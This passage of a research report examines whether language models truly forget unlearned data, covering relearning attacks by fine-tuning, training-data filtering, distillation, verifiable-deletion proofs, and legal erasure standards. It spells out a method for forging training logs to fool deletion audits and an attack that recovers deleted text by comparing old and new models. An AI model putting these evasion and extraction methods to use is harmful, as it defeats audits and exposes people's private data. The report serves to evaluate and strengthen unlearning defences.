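Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, developed the idea further. They found that most unlearning methods mainly change the directions along which a model's activations vary most, and that fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along one direction is

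1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along a strong direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it will have reversed only about 2%, and reaching 90% would take a hundred times as many steps.

Xiao and colleagues argue that training longer would not help an attacker much, although it would if this formula were the whole explanation. They say weak directions mostly hold details specific to single texts, so the updates from different training examples cancel out. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates on the weak directions.

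In these tests, Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 80% of each forget set and scored on the held-out facts. The WMDP attacks ran for 100 passes through the data. The scores below are the average probability, in percent, that the model gave the correct option before and after fine-tuning. SAM is a training technique that makes the forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
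|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 → 57.0 | 29.0 → 69.0 | 46.1 → 64.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 23.9 → 57.1 | 25.9 → 66.7 | 27.9 → 63.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| CIR with SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

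These results are much better than the 88% recovery of 2024, and the CIR models lost almost none of their general knowledge. After fine-tuning, MCU has the lowest scores on biology and Years. SAM did slightly better on cybersecurity, although the paper describes its benefits as limited and inconsistent. MCU also improved results in two other models, but Qwen3-8B still rose from 29.0 to 36.4 on cybersecurity.

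Chen and colleagues instead zero out weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Fine-tuning on retained material has little effect on these weights because it hardly uses them. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing them lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and fine-tuning on retained material did not raise it again. But the model's MMLU score also fell from 79% to 67%, a large loss for a model that people want to use.

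Xiao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against MCU. The attacker trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the facts in the training set. A real attacker who had the original model would not need to do this, but a developer always has it and can use it for testing. The MCU model's score on held-out facts rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 for cybersecurity and from 23.9 to 28.0 for biology. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the cybersecurity score further, to 31.6, although the researchers call their attack a strictly stronger threat model.

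Neither attack included a reference model, so we can't tell how much of the remaining rise came from re-teaching. The tests were also small, with about 41 held-out questions from the 203 in the cybersecurity forget set and about 29 from the 144 in the biology set. A model that still knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 32.5% on average, and 29 questions are too few to distinguish that reliably from the 25% expected from guessing alone.

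## Proof from how the model was made

A developer can show how a model was made instead of testing the finished model for information. If the unwanted text never entered the training data, or the developer rebuilt the model without it, the model can't have learned anything from that text. Replacing a name in the source text before making a PDF works for the same reason.

Evidence of how a model was made mainly supports the records claim, that certain training records have no influence on the model. Inspecting the weights can't replace this evidence, because different training data can produce the same weights.

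### One model, two histories

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, start from the way training works. At each step, the developer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would adjust the weights, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Only the average matters, so two batches with no examples in common can have the same effect. A developer who wants to avoid a deletion request can exploit this:

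1. During training, the developer logs each batch and the weights it produced. An auditor can check the log by repeating any step, but has to allow a small error because computers round numbers differently.
2. Someone asks the developer to delete a record. The developer finds every step whose batch contained it.
3. For each of these steps, the developer searches the remaining data for a batch that would have changed the weights in the same way, within the allowed error.
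4. The developer writes the new batches into the log and leaves the weights alone.

A developer can remove a record from a training log, without retraining the model, so that the log still passes an auditor's check. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If a model counts as having unlearned a record whenever training without that record could have produced its weights, the developer has met the definition without changing the model. A valid log doesn't prove retraining either, since a forger can also supply one. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can check it.

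Forging gets easier as batches get larger, because the averages of large random samples differ less. If two datasets are random samples from the same source, the probability that one can forge a log of m steps made with the other is at least

[(1 − r)(1 − rⁿ)]^m, where r = σ² / (bε²).

Here b is the number of examples in a batch, n is the number of substitute batches, σ² measures how much the adjustments from single examples vary, and ε is half the allowed error. If r is 0.01 and there are many substitute batches, the formula guarantees only a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) that forging is possible over 1,000 steps. Making the batches 100 times larger reduces r to 0.0001 and raises the guaranteed chance to 90%. A developer who can keep collecting data and enlarging the batches can therefore make forging almost certainly possible for any allowed error above zero.

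The researchers tried forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They picked training steps at random. For each step, they set aside one image, drew random batches from the other images and kept the batch that best reproduced the original step. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 10⁻⁶. The error was still below 10⁻⁴ when they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

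### What forging leaves open

These small errors are less impressive than they look. The learning rate was 0.01, so one image in a batch of 1,000 moves the weights by only a hundred-thousandth of its gradient. Swapping that image for another, even one chosen without a search, would barely change the result. Handwritten digits also resemble one another, whereas a document with the only mention of Jane Doe's phone number may have no good substitute, because no other text trains the model to produce that number. Thudi and colleagues leave language models to later work.

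Even a perfect forgery leaves the record's influence in the model, because the developer chose substitute batches that closely reproduce the record's effect. Picking the best of 1,000 batches at each step can pass on up to 10 bits of information about the record (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), even though none of the batches contains it. In honest retraining, the developer draws batches without regard to the deleted record. An auditor can't tell from the weights or the log which of the two happened, so there is still reason to audit the procedure itself.

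Yoon, Jun and No define unlearning by comparing the whole range of models that two procedures could produce. Thudi and colleagues argue that a forger could match that range too, by controlling how often each batch is drawn. A definition can rule this out by requiring random batches, but an auditor with one set of weights still can't tell whether the developer chose them at random.

The argument concerns the model's training data rather than what the model retains. The forgery doesn't change the weights, so a model that could recite the phone number before the forgery can still recite it afterwards. Extracting the number disproves any claim that the weights no longer contain it, whatever the log shows.

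### Retraining without the data

If an auditor can confirm that a developer deleted certain records and retrained from scratch, the records claim and the reference claim are true by construction. The weights claim may still be false, because other documents may contain the same information.

Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for deletions. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a separate model on each part and combine the models' answers. They can then delete a record by retraining one model on a tenth of the data, provided that no other part contains a copy. Thudi and colleagues note that even this may take too much computation.

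### Filtering the training data

A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can remove it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon.

A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. Only about 8% of the pretraining set reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version removed that entire 8% without using the classifier.

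The researchers measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. On multiple-choice questions, they scored higher than a model that knew nothing should have. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, lowered scores further.

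Filtering had a clearer advantage under fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on 305 million tokens of the unwanted biology over about 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two processors. They estimate that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect good training text to be harder to get, since WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

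Removing whole documents also discards harmless sentences and misses harmful ones in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with a 7,000th of the training compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

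Hiding the medical words completely worked better than leaving them in as context without training the model to predict them. A model trained with the words hidden needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as an RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one, while a model trained with them as context needed only three times as much as the RMU model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got results that make filtering look much easier to undo. They also filtered out medicine, then counted how many tokens of medical articles from PubMed a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In one version, they added suppression: after every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the removed documents. These are the results in millions of tokens:

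| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The 100,000 tokens that undid document filtering in the largest model are about the length of a novel, far too little to teach medicine. The model was probably learning mostly how medical articles are written, or already knew a good deal of medicine from text the filter had missed. O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts, which is closer to the evidence needed to show that a model has forgotten something.

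With suppression, relearning took 20 times as much training in the largest model. But the developer can no longer use its records to show that the model was never trained on the documents the filter removed, because suppression trains the model on them to make it worse at predicting them.

### What gets past a filter

A list of technical terms won't catch a paraphrase in everyday words, and an English list may miss a translation. Classifiers make mistakes too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can find 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting 56% of what it flags is harmless. At that rate, it would miss 2,000 out of 100,000 hazardous documents.

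To see how much such leftovers matter, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford likewise found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They warn that more capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that remain.

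Shilov and colleagues propose reserving a small set of weights for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as unwanted can change only those weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject tend to change the same weights, so missed labels do less harm. In a model trained on Wikipedia, relearning biology took 92 million tokens after this treatment. It took 85 or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was, and 13 million after RMU. The method slowed learning of everything else by 6%. Since the model trains on the unwanted text, the developer has to show that the text's influence stayed in the reserved weights.

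A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking hindered them, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. Filtering therefore can't support an output claim about a product that searches the web.

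Filtered models also show why a probe needs a reference model. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical words from other words, and the probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. So a model's ability to recognise a subject doesn't show that it knows the facts in it.

An outsider can rely on filtering only if the developer documents it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates and scrubbing personal information from all the pretraining data, but its section on filtering gives no error rates.

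### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to separate what a model does from what its weights contain.

Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. Then they trained two student models to imitate the reference model in both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both came to match the reference model's outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started with the bilingual model's weights relearned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the reference model.

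Behaving like a reference model therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Starting from random weights removed the knowledge, as it did in the tiny networks that Kodama, Cohen and colleagues studied.

Developers rarely have a reference model to imitate, so the researchers next used unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a reference model. Results were worse when the teacher was poor. In a test where models had to forget multiplication and division, RMU also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The RMU model's student was also easier to retrain. *DUET* (2026) reports that a student trained to copy all the behaviour of a model damaged by gradient ascent forgot poorly and inherited the damage.

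Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and repairs them by distillation. The student starts with

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. A higher α made the model harder to retrain but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

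UNDO did less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing model with far more knowledge to preserve. It slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Starting the student from random weights guarantees that nothing carries over directly from the old model, but the student can still learn a fact from the teacher's probabilities. If gradient ascent has made the true postcode the least likely answer, a student that copies all the probabilities may copy that clue. Lee and colleagues also distilled on unlabelled training data, which can include the unwanted documents. A developer who uses this method can't claim that those documents had no influence on the student.

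### Proving that a procedure ran

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a way for users to check a deletion without trusting the company that performs it. The company and its users first agree on procedures for training and unlearning. The company then has to prove three things:

- When it adds data, the new model came from running the agreed training procedure on a dataset that it has committed to.
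- When it deletes a record, it ran the agreed unlearning procedure, and the new dataset does not contain that record.
- No later update has put the record back.

The proofs are short files called SNARKs. Checking one takes much less work than repeating the computation, and producing one for a false statement is practically impossible. Chains of hashes let users confirm that a deleted record has stayed out of the dataset. The researchers built the system for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all tiny compared with a language model.

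A valid proof shows that the company ran the agreed procedure, not that the procedure works. Gradient ascent, for example, is unreliable, so proof that the company used it doesn't establish that the model has forgotten the text. The company could also add the same text again under a new identifier, for instance through a fake user. Eisenhofer and colleagues don't try to prevent this, because an honest user might happen to have the same data.

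Thudi and colleagues point out that forging also remains possible, because a company can choose data that imitates a deleted record and then prove exactly which data it used. Preventing this would require further rules about where the data comes from.

### Planting a marker

Users can run a simpler check by planting a marker in their own data. Suppose a novelist generates 1,000 random ten-digit codes, puts one on her website, and keeps the other 999 secret. If a model has learned the published code, it should give that code a higher probability than the secret ones. She confirms this, asks the company to delete her site from the training data, and repeats the test on the new model. A model never trained on the code would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first, so if the published code still ranks first, her text almost certainly still influences the model.

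A middling rank is much weaker evidence of deletion. The company could have spotted the code and removed only that, or made the model unlearn the code but not the novel extracts around it. A code ranked last would suggest that the company had trained the model against it. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it works only if the original model learned the code.

### Comparing the model before and after

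Even exact retraining can expose the deleted text if someone has kept the earlier model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume that an attacker has both versions, or has saved the old model's probabilities, and knows the first half of each deleted text. The attack scores each possible next token by

log p(new) + w × [log p(old) − log p(new)],

where p(old) and p(new) are the probabilities from the two models and w sets how much their difference counts. It considers only tokens that the old model found reasonably likely.

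Suppose a deleted medical record says that a patient has asthma. The old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 30%, so using it alone would give the wrong diagnosis. The new model still gives "diabetes" 40% but "asthma" only 5%. With w at 2, the score ranks tokens by p(old)² ÷ p(new), which is 0.4 for diabetes and 1.8 for asthma, so the drop in asthma's probability reveals the correct diagnosis.

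Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the texts. The results show how often each approach recovered the whole second half of a deleted text:

| Dataset | Model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
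| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new model revealed almost nothing by itself, so the retraining had worked. But anyone who already had the old model could extract more after the deletion than before it. This attack helped less when the old model had memorised the texts more thoroughly, since there was less left to gain. Deleting more texts at once made little difference, so a developer can't count on hiding one person's request among many.

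Two differently redacted releases of the same document can reveal a name in a similar way. Suppose an agency deletes a source's surname from a memo and releases it in Times New Roman, where only Evans and Lewis fit the gap. Another agency later releases the same memo in a font where only Lewis and Moore fit. Neither file contains the name, but only Lewis fits both. The agencies could have prevented this by releasing the same redacted file, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

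### Traces in the new model alone

An attacker may not need the old model to find out what a developer tried to remove, because unnaturally low probabilities or conspicuous refusals can reveal it.

Retraining without one obscure person's records should avoid such traces, since the new model will treat that person's name like any other it has never seen. Filtering out a whole subject leaves a more obvious gap. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", so a user could easily guess what was missing from its training data by asking a few medical questions.

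## Standards of proof already used for erased data

Companies wiped disks, anonymised records and defended against copyright claims long before anyone tried to make a language model forget. The rules for these tasks differ on who must prove that information is gone, how hard to assume someone will try to find it, and whether following an accepted procedure is enough.

### Erasing a disk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-88, a guideline for erasing disks, phones, paper and other media. NIST wrote it for federal agencies, but anyone may use it. Revision 2 replaced the 2014 version on 26 September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". They describe three levels:

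| Level | Who should be unable to recover the data | Typical technique | Device afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone using the device's ordinary interface | Overwriting, or a factory reset | Usable |
| Purge | A laboratory with the most advanced techniques, such as a national government's | A built-in erase command, or erasing the encryption key | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | The same kind of laboratory | Melting or burning | Unusable |

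Clear can leave data suppressed rather than erased. On a basic phone, a factory reset may delete only the pointers to the files, and this still counts as Clear if the phone's interface doesn't help a user get the files back. An owner of moderately confidential data may accept the risk that someone with enough time and skill could recover some of it.

Even a real overwrite can miss data. In one of the draft's examples, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but users can address only 900. Their data may be anywhere in the full 1,024, so overwriting every location they can reach leaves 12% of the drive untouched. Flash memory has a similar problem, because it spreads data across cells that ordinary write commands can't select. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that people who learned to overwrite magnetic disks may be exposing their data by doing the same to flash drives.

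They also advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, in some cases up to 39, and recommend purging or destroying it instead. More passes don't help with storage that the write command never reaches. Similarly, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until it damaged the model, and the forgotten answers still came back.

Cryptographic erase avoids the need to reach every storage location. If a device has encrypted everything it stores, the owner can erase just the key, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the encrypted data in place. With a 128-bit key and a sound algorithm, recovering the data could mean trying up to 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The data counts as purged because nobody can feasibly read it, even though all of it may still be on the disk. The disk would therefore fail the zero-information definition that Deeb and Roger use for models.

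Erasing the encryption key protects the data only if the device encrypted the data before storing it and the owner erases every copy of the key, including backups. The protection is also only as strong as the weaker of the key and the algorithm, so a flaw discovered in the algorithm years later could expose disks that passed every check at the time.

### Checks and records for erased disks

Sanitization verification checks whether the operation finished properly, either by inspecting the remains of a destroyed disk or by reading the erase tool's completion status and looking for errors. Validation, which Chandramouli and Hibbard present as one of the revision's improvements, checks whether the erasure was effective given the sensitivity of the data. Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, reports that the final version calls for both.

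Verifying erasure depends heavily on trusting the manufacturer. A drive can report that its erase command succeeded even if the manufacturer implemented the command badly, and the owner cannot easily inspect the hidden storage. NIST says the final version of its guidelines addresses how to establish trust in these implementations. That version leaves most of the techniques to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, or to NSA specifications.

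The organisation also fills in a certificate for each device. According to Blancco, this includes the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, as well as the level of sanitization and the technique used. If that technique later turns out to be unreliable, a reader can use the certificate to identify the device again.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer has an interest in showing that its model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the regulation, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to qualify, two things must both have an "insignificant" likelihood:

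- someone extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- someone obtaining such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Direct extraction corresponds roughly to a claim about the model's weights, and querying to a claim about its outputs. A filter on the model's answers would therefore help only against querying.

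The assessment has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. This test assumes a weaker adversary than the government laboratory in SP 800-88, but it covers more than ordinary users. The law firm Slaughter and May says that authorities should judge the likely means by objective factors, including the context in which the developer releases the model. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that authorities should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure, so a developer can't assume that weights on its own servers will stay there.

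If the weights are public, an authority could reasonably expect someone to try fine-tuning the model. Łucki and colleagues brought an RMU model most of the way back to its original score by fine-tuning it on only five examples. The authority could also expect people to compare an unlearned model with the earlier version they had already downloaded.

Authorities decide case by case, starting from the developer's documentation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the model's design, analysis, testing and documentation as possible parts of the assessment. One attack it suggests considering is model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model. In its advice on applying the opinion, IAPP says the developer's records should cover the likelihood of extraction. A developer that followed a respected unlearning procedure but never tried to recover the data would have little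 evidence of that likelihood to record.

The test sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the result depends on whether the likelihood is measured per answer or across all answers. If a model reveals someone's address in one out of a million relevant answers, a single user will almost never see it, but it will appear about ten times in ten million such answers. Because the test includes data that people obtain by accident, a developer should report both the leak rate per answer and the expected number of leaks in actual use.

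The opinion's anonymity test also applies to a whole model rather than to one person's data. Dorian, in the earlier example, was falsely accused of fraud by a model. If the developer removes every trace of him, he could have what he asked for, but the model may still contain data about thousands of other people and so not be anonymous. The EDPB's account of the likely attacker is useful for his case, but the anonymity test doesn't determine whether his data has been erased.

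### Song lyrics in Munich

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the music collecting society sued over lyrics by nine German artists, including Herbert Grönemeyer. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, according to Klos (2025), so they disputed whether the models had memorised them. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA.

The court took memorisation to mean that the weights contained the training text itself, not just information drawn from it. According to PwC's *LG München*, the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' outputs and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. CMS explains that it made no difference to the court that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread across many weights, because the model could still produce them in recognisable form. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA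 v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* summarises the finding as lyrics "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

This inference from a model's output to its contents is sound, because a long passage that the user didn't supply must already have been stored in the model. The inference would be much weaker for a birth year or a blood type, which a model could guess.

Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court treated storing the lyrics in the model and showing them to a user as separate acts of reproduction. GEMA's evidence was what the models produced when prompted, so it doesn't settle whether lyrics that return only after fine-tuning are still "reproducibly contained" in the model.

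OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, thinks the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. Preiss and Hersey (2025) report in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* that the company's early statements focused on the finding that its models are a copy of the training data.

The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno. The Suno ruling was not yet final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. Rath had reported that Suno must pay damages, but laut.de says the court had not finally decided on payments. Suno admitted using "Forever Young", among other songs, during development but denied copying directly. The Freelance reports that the court heard academic research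 on extracting training data from models, so studies like those used to test unlearning have already been presented in court.

An adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This liability would concern the answers users see, so suppressing infringing answers can help.

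### Photographs in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' main copyright claim against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

The two courts decided different disputes, although this finding looks like the opposite of the Munich one. Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs or was a copy of them, as both William Fry and Burges Salmon point out. It argued that the model was an "infringing copy" in the special sense of a UK statute, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The judge therefore didn't have to choose between rival attempts to extract the photographs. Her finding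 about storage is weak evidence about what image models contain in general, and even weaker evidence about language models.

Getty had dropped its other copyright claims before the ruling. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It dropped a claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

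The judge allowed Getty to appeal, saying that the appeal had a real prospect of success and that no court had considered the issue before (National Archives, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A key copyright question is whether a model can be an infringing copy without storing a copy of the work. If it can, a developer could prove that every photograph was gone from the weights and still lose, because liability would depend on how the developer made the model. Only evidence about the training would help, as with a records claim.

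### Who has to prove it

| Rule | Who has to make the case | Who might look for the data | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-88 | The organisation erasing the data | An ordinary user for clear, an advanced laboratory for purge and destroy | A technique suited to the device, plus checks and a record |
| EDPB opinion | The developer, to a data protection authority | Anyone using reasonably likely means, including the developer | Documented analysis and tests showing an insignificant likelihood |
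| *GEMA v OpenAI* | The rights holder | Someone prompting the model for lyrics | Outputs that match the training text too well for chance |
| *Getty v Stability AI* | The rights holder | Nobody, since Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs | The legal meaning of "infringing copy" |

Who has the burden of proof matters most when nobody has tested a model properly. A developer who asks an authority to treat such a model as anonymous should fail, because the developer hasn't demonstrated anything. But if a rights holder sues over the same model and can't extract the work, the developer may win. Winning this way is therefore not evidence that the model has forgotten the work.

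The party with the burden of proof may also be unable to meet it. A rights holder with access only to a chatbot can't train probes or fine-tune the weights, and usually can't see where the developer trained the model or on what data. The developer has the weights, the forget set and the training records, so it can test a claim of forgetting better than anyone it is trying to convince. That is a good reason to follow the EDPB and expect the developer to produce the evidence.

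### What carries over to a model

Unlearning most resembles what Chandramouli and Hibbard call partial sanitization, erasing some of the data on a device and keeping the rest. They prefer to erase the whole device whenever possible, because data may have spilled into other areas, for instance when a drive moves it away from a damaged block. They consider partial erasure better than none and accept it in some circumstances, such as when one of several customers sharing a drive leaves and the data centre keeps control of the drive.

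A developer who serves a model from its own servers is in a similar position to the data centre, while publishing the weights is like handing over the drive. The equivalent of erasing the whole device is to discard the model and train another without the unwanted data. A model is a harder case than a drive because a drive has separate areas for separate customers, while a fact in a model has no known boundary.

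Relying on a procedure, as SP 800-88 allows, is harder to justify for unlearning. A disk's owner can rely on an erase command because engineers know how that kind of disk stores data and can design the command to reach all of it. No unlearning method rests on comparable knowledge of how models store information. Running gradient ascent or RMU without errors shows only that the program finished, and a cryptographic proof of the run shows only that the developer ran it. Both are verification in NIST's sense. Validation would mean trying to recover the information, and even then the result covers only the methods tried, as the Australian tests of Acrobat showed. Retraining without certain records is the exception, because the procedure itself establishes that those records had no influence on the new model.

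The advice to match the erasure technique to the storage medium applies to language models too. Overwriting worked on magnetic disks but failed on flash drives that looked the same to their users. Similarly, an unlearning method that works on facts learned in fine-tuning may fail on facts learned in pretraining.

Shilov and colleagues' method of setting reserved weights to zero after training is only roughly comparable to cryptographic erase, which destroys the key to encrypted data. The developer has to reserve the weights before training, just as a disk has to encrypt data before storing it, and neither method removes information that ended up elsewhere. A developer who finds an unwanted fact in a model trained without reserved weights can't use this method to remove it.

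Most of an erasure certificate would be easy to adapt for a language model. A hash of the weights could replace the serial number, and the unlearning method and its settings could replace the erasure technique. The level of erasure would be harder to state. For a disk, "Purge" indicates what kind of laboratory attack the erasure should withstand. Models have no agreed equivalent, so the developer would have to specify which attacks the unlearning should withstand and how much access and budget the attacker is assumed to have.

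## Deciding how much evidence a claim needs

An audit can produce results that seem to conflict. For example, a model might answer no questions about the material it was meant to forget, then answer many of them after fine-tuning. Whether the developer's claim still holds depends on what the developer promised and which attackers the promise covered. Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require, partly because they have different attackers in mind.

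### When tests of the answers are enough

Suppose people can reach a model only through a company's monitored service. They can't fine-tune it or read its activations, and the company can block an account that asks for the same address a hundred times. If someone finds a prompt that gets past the defences, the company can fix the problem for every user at once. These users can't get a fact that comes out only after fine-tuning, so testing the model's answers addresses the actual risk.

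Bogen and colleagues think that the people concerned often care mainly about suppressing outputs, and that reasonable efforts may be enough in some legal contexts even if the results are imperfect. The EU court's 2019 ruling on search results set a similar standard. Google's measures had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them.

Testing the whole product also finds leaks that no test of the weights could find. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of AI memory systems that kept both raw records and summaries of them. Deleting only the records left a leakage score of 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another, because the summaries still contained the information. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the scores, and deleting everything brought them to zero.

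The tests have to resemble what users will do. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue that passing a fixed benchmark supports only a claim about that benchmark, even when wider testing costs too much. In their example, Llama 3 unlearned some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark in English. It then met TOFU's criterion for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi written in its own script.

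A model meets this criterion when a statistical test finds no clear difference between its scores and a reference model's. Failing it doesn't prove that the model leaks the facts, since the scores could differ for another reason. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a test with few questions will often miss a real difference.

### When the weights have to withstand attack

Publishing the weights removes all of the service's protections. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model's output is filtered only if whoever runs the model adds a filter. Attackers can try as often as they like without anyone noticing, and because their downloaded copy doesn't change, they can try again years later with better methods.

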